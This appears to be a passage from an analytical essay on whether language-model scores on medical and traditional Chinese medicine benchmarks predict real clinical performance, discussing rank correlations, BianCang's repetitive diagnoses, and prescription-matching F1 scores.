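The participants weren't ill, and real fear might make people more careful or less careful. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it's unclear whether people using them would do better. A newer model might ask more questions before answering, which would help when users leave out symptoms, but only a test with people could show how much.

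### Rankings that do carry over

Some evidence points the other way. Luo and colleagues tested 71 models on 1,100 medical exam questions and compared the resulting ranking with those from ten outside evaluations. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them.

| Outside evaluation | Models in common | Tau with exam accuracy | Pairs in the same order |
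|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences on medical questions | 36 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Experts' preferences on medical questions | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Safety | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Summarising clinical notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

The last column is calculated from tau, ignoring ties. Results on exam questions clearly help predict which answers people will prefer, but they may not help predict which model writes the better summary, since the negative figure could be due to chance.

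The models in this study ranged from about 3 billion parameters to over 400 billion. A very large model tends to beat a very small one at almost everything, so moderate agreement is easy to get. A hospital choosing among three leading models would learn less from the exam ranking than these figures suggest. None of the outside evaluations measured what happened to patients.

Low scores on realistic cases are weaker evidence against exams than they appear. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from recent published case reports with the help of 239 physicians. The best of 26 models got only 35.7% of the cases right, and senior physicians did better than most of the models. This shows that the cases are hard, but models could score far lower on them than on an exam and still rank in the same order. The cases were also chosen for publication, so they are probably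 more unusual than those doctors see on an ordinary day.

### The same lung disease, 42 times

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested BianCang, a model specialised in traditional Chinese medicine, one on licensing questions and the other on real outpatient cases. In *Lingdan-V2*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that two versions of BianCang scored 88.9% and 91.2% on the licensing questions in the LingLan benchmark (also called LingLanMedBench). *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* gave BianCang 60 outpatient cases, and it diagnosed the same lung disorder in 42 of them. One of these patients had kidney disease and another had breast cancer that had spread. BianCang diagnosed a common cold in a woman with delayed periods and prescribed Mahuang Tang.

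The two studies may have used different versions of BianCang, and such repetitive output could come partly from the way the team ran the model. Still, anyone who chose BianCang for its exam score would have had no warning of the repetition. Reviewing the exam questions could not have revealed it either, because the questions were probably sound.

The exam was a better predictor of DeepSeek-R1's performance in the outpatient study. The model scored 95.0% on the licensing questions and beat the physicians' average score on 58 of the study's 60 cases.

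That outpatient study also used a panel, but to judge answers instead of questions. Five senior practitioners scored each report without knowing whether a model or a physician had written it. These scores are much closer to criterion evidence than a review of items is, though they are still opinion. Reports scored higher the closer they were to the experts' expectations and to actual practice, and the raters could refer to what the treating physician had done.

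Seven junior physicians also redid the cases with DeepSeek's suggestions, and their scores rose by an average of 0.84 on the five-point scale. All seven must have improved, since the reported p-value of 0.016 is the lowest possible for this test with seven people. But no comparison group redid the cases without the suggestions, so the physicians could have improved just by seeing the cases a second time. They could also have gained by copying DeepSeek's answers, which the raters already liked.

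### A record shows what the doctor prescribed

Hua and colleagues did without a panel and compared models' prescriptions directly with the recorded ones. Their measure, F1, is

F1 = 2*m* / (*n* + *r*)

where *m* is the number of herbs that match, *n* is the number in the model's prescription and *r* is the number in the record. These are some of their results on LingLan:

| Model | Licensing questions | Agreement with recorded prescriptions (F1) |
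|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% | 32.3% |
| Lingdan-14B-R1 | 91.7% | 37.0% |
| ShizhenGPT-32B | 90.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.1% | 25.4% |

The exam identifies the weakest model but gives little information about the others. Lingdan and ShizhenGPT are one point apart on the licensing questions and ten points apart on prescriptions. The team trained Lingdan, its own model, to match recorded prescriptions, so it should do well on the prescription measure.

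The last column measures how closely a model's ingredients match the physician's, not whether the treatment is good. Suppose a patient isn't sweating and the physician prescribes Mahuang Tang, which has four herbs. A model prescribes Guizhi Tang, which has five and is for patients who are sweating. The two formulas share cinnamon twig and licorice, so the wrong formula gets an F1 of 2 × 2 / (4 + 5), or 44%, which is higher than the best model's average. (LingLan's five-herb minimum rules out this exact case.) A model that chose a good formula with different ingredients would score close to zero.

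The team also tested models on 4,348 private hospital cases of what TCM calls spleen and stomach disease. Training on prescriptions raised Lingdan's F1 on these cases from 35.1% to 52.8%. The share of recorded herbs that it named rose from 27.1% to 55.4%, while the share of its herbs that appeared in the record hardly changed, from 52.0% to 51.8%. The model learned to write prescriptions about twice as long, roughly the length that physicians write. That takes some skill, because the extra herbs matched the records about as often as the others, but the longer prescriptions aren't obviously better medicine.

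Some of the gain may come from the model learning one specialist's habits. A single specialist contributed the 14,363 spleen and stomach cases used in this training, and the paper doesn't say whether the same specialist treated the patients in the test. When Hua and colleagues varied the number of physicians whose cases they trained on, the model improved most with one physician, less with five, and less again with 10 and 20. They attribute this to physicians treating similar patients differently. Practitioners often disagree about patterns, so it should be much easier to train a model to agree with one doctor than with the profession as a whole.

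Agreement with a record measures conformity to practice. In the outpatient study, the models tended to prescribe more herbs and larger total doses than the physicians did. In the 37 cases where both used *Bupleuri Radix*, the models prescribed an average of 7.56 grams more of it. They sometimes added expensive ginseng, or pangolin scales, which come from a protected animal. A physician would want to know all of this before using such a model, but the comparison can't show whose dose of *Bupleuri Radix* was right.

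*A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (2025) introduces TCM-BEST4SDT, which uses a specially trained model to score how well a prescription fits the patient's pattern. A sensible formula therefore doesn't lose marks just because the physician chose a different one. However, this method only checks the prescription against traditional Chinese medical theory and doesn't test whether the treatments the theory recommends work.

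Only outcomes can show whether a prescription helps patients, and even records that include them are limited evidence. Some of the cases collected for the outpatient study include follow-up visits that describe how the patient responded. The study didn't score models on these visits, and doing so would have been hard because the notes describe what happened after the physician's prescription, not what would have happened after the model's. Most people with colds also recover whatever they take, so a note that a patient was better after five days is very weak support for Mahuang Tang.

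Some benchmarks in Western medicine take their answer key from what later happened to patients. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes *EHRSHOT*, which tests whether a model can predict patients' risks from their records over time. A TCM question bank could use later events too, for instance by testing whether a model can predict which patients will come back with the same complaint. The answer key would then not depend on one physician's opinion, but a model can predict who will get worse without being able to recommend a treatment that helps.

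Finding out whether a model's advice helps patients requires giving it to some and not to others. Suppose 60% of patients recover within a week under ordinary care, and the advice would raise that to 70%. A trial would need about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a normal size for a medical trial, but running one takes much more work than asking ten experts to read some questions.

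### Does a test of knowledge have to predict care?

A benchmark's authors could reply that this doesn't count against their test, because they designed it to measure whether a model knows the textbooks. A test of knowledge can be valid even if knowledge isn't enough, just as an anatomy exam can be valid even if some students who pass it make poor surgeons.

The reply holds for testers who stick to it, because under Kane's approach evidence has to support only the claim the tester makes. Even Bean and colleagues accept that standard benchmarks may measure the medical information stored in a model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) goes further and calls good benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient for predicting how a model will perform in use. It attributes the gap between benchmark performance and performance in use mostly to unstated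 assumptions, such as that real users will give clear and complete information, and argues that better questions can't settle some of them. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) likewise treats knowledge tests as an early signal that captures recall more than real-world usefulness.

Calling a good exam score "necessary" may be a little strong. Llama 3's results on hospital notes and Lingdan's on prescriptions suggest that a model can get a middling exam score and still come first at a task. Using the exam to rule out models that fail it outright still seems sensible.

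Few benchmark papers stick to the modest claim. Huang and colleagues could make it for two of the three sets in TCM-3CEval, which cover basic subjects and the classics. The third set is meant to measure clinical decision-making, and they call it an important basis for assessing a model's "clinical application value". That claim needs evidence about care, which the experts could not provide by checking the set's 150 items for accuracy and representativeness.

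The TCM-3CEval paper lists validation on real medical records as future work, and the TCM-5CEval paper calls it a "critical next step".

The TCM-5CEval team could compare its benchmark scores with performance on real cases without waiting for a trial. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run public benchmarks and their own cases on the same models, then publish only the scores, so that patient records stay in the hospital. The TCM-5CEval team already has results for 15 models. If a TCM hospital tested the same 15 on a few hundred of its patients' cases, with several practitioners judging each answer blind, the team could compare the two sets of scores directly. With only 15 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could be due to chance, but it would be the first measure of whether models that score higher on the clinical questions also handle actual patients better. If the correlation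 were near zero, the team could keep the questions but stop calling them "clinical".
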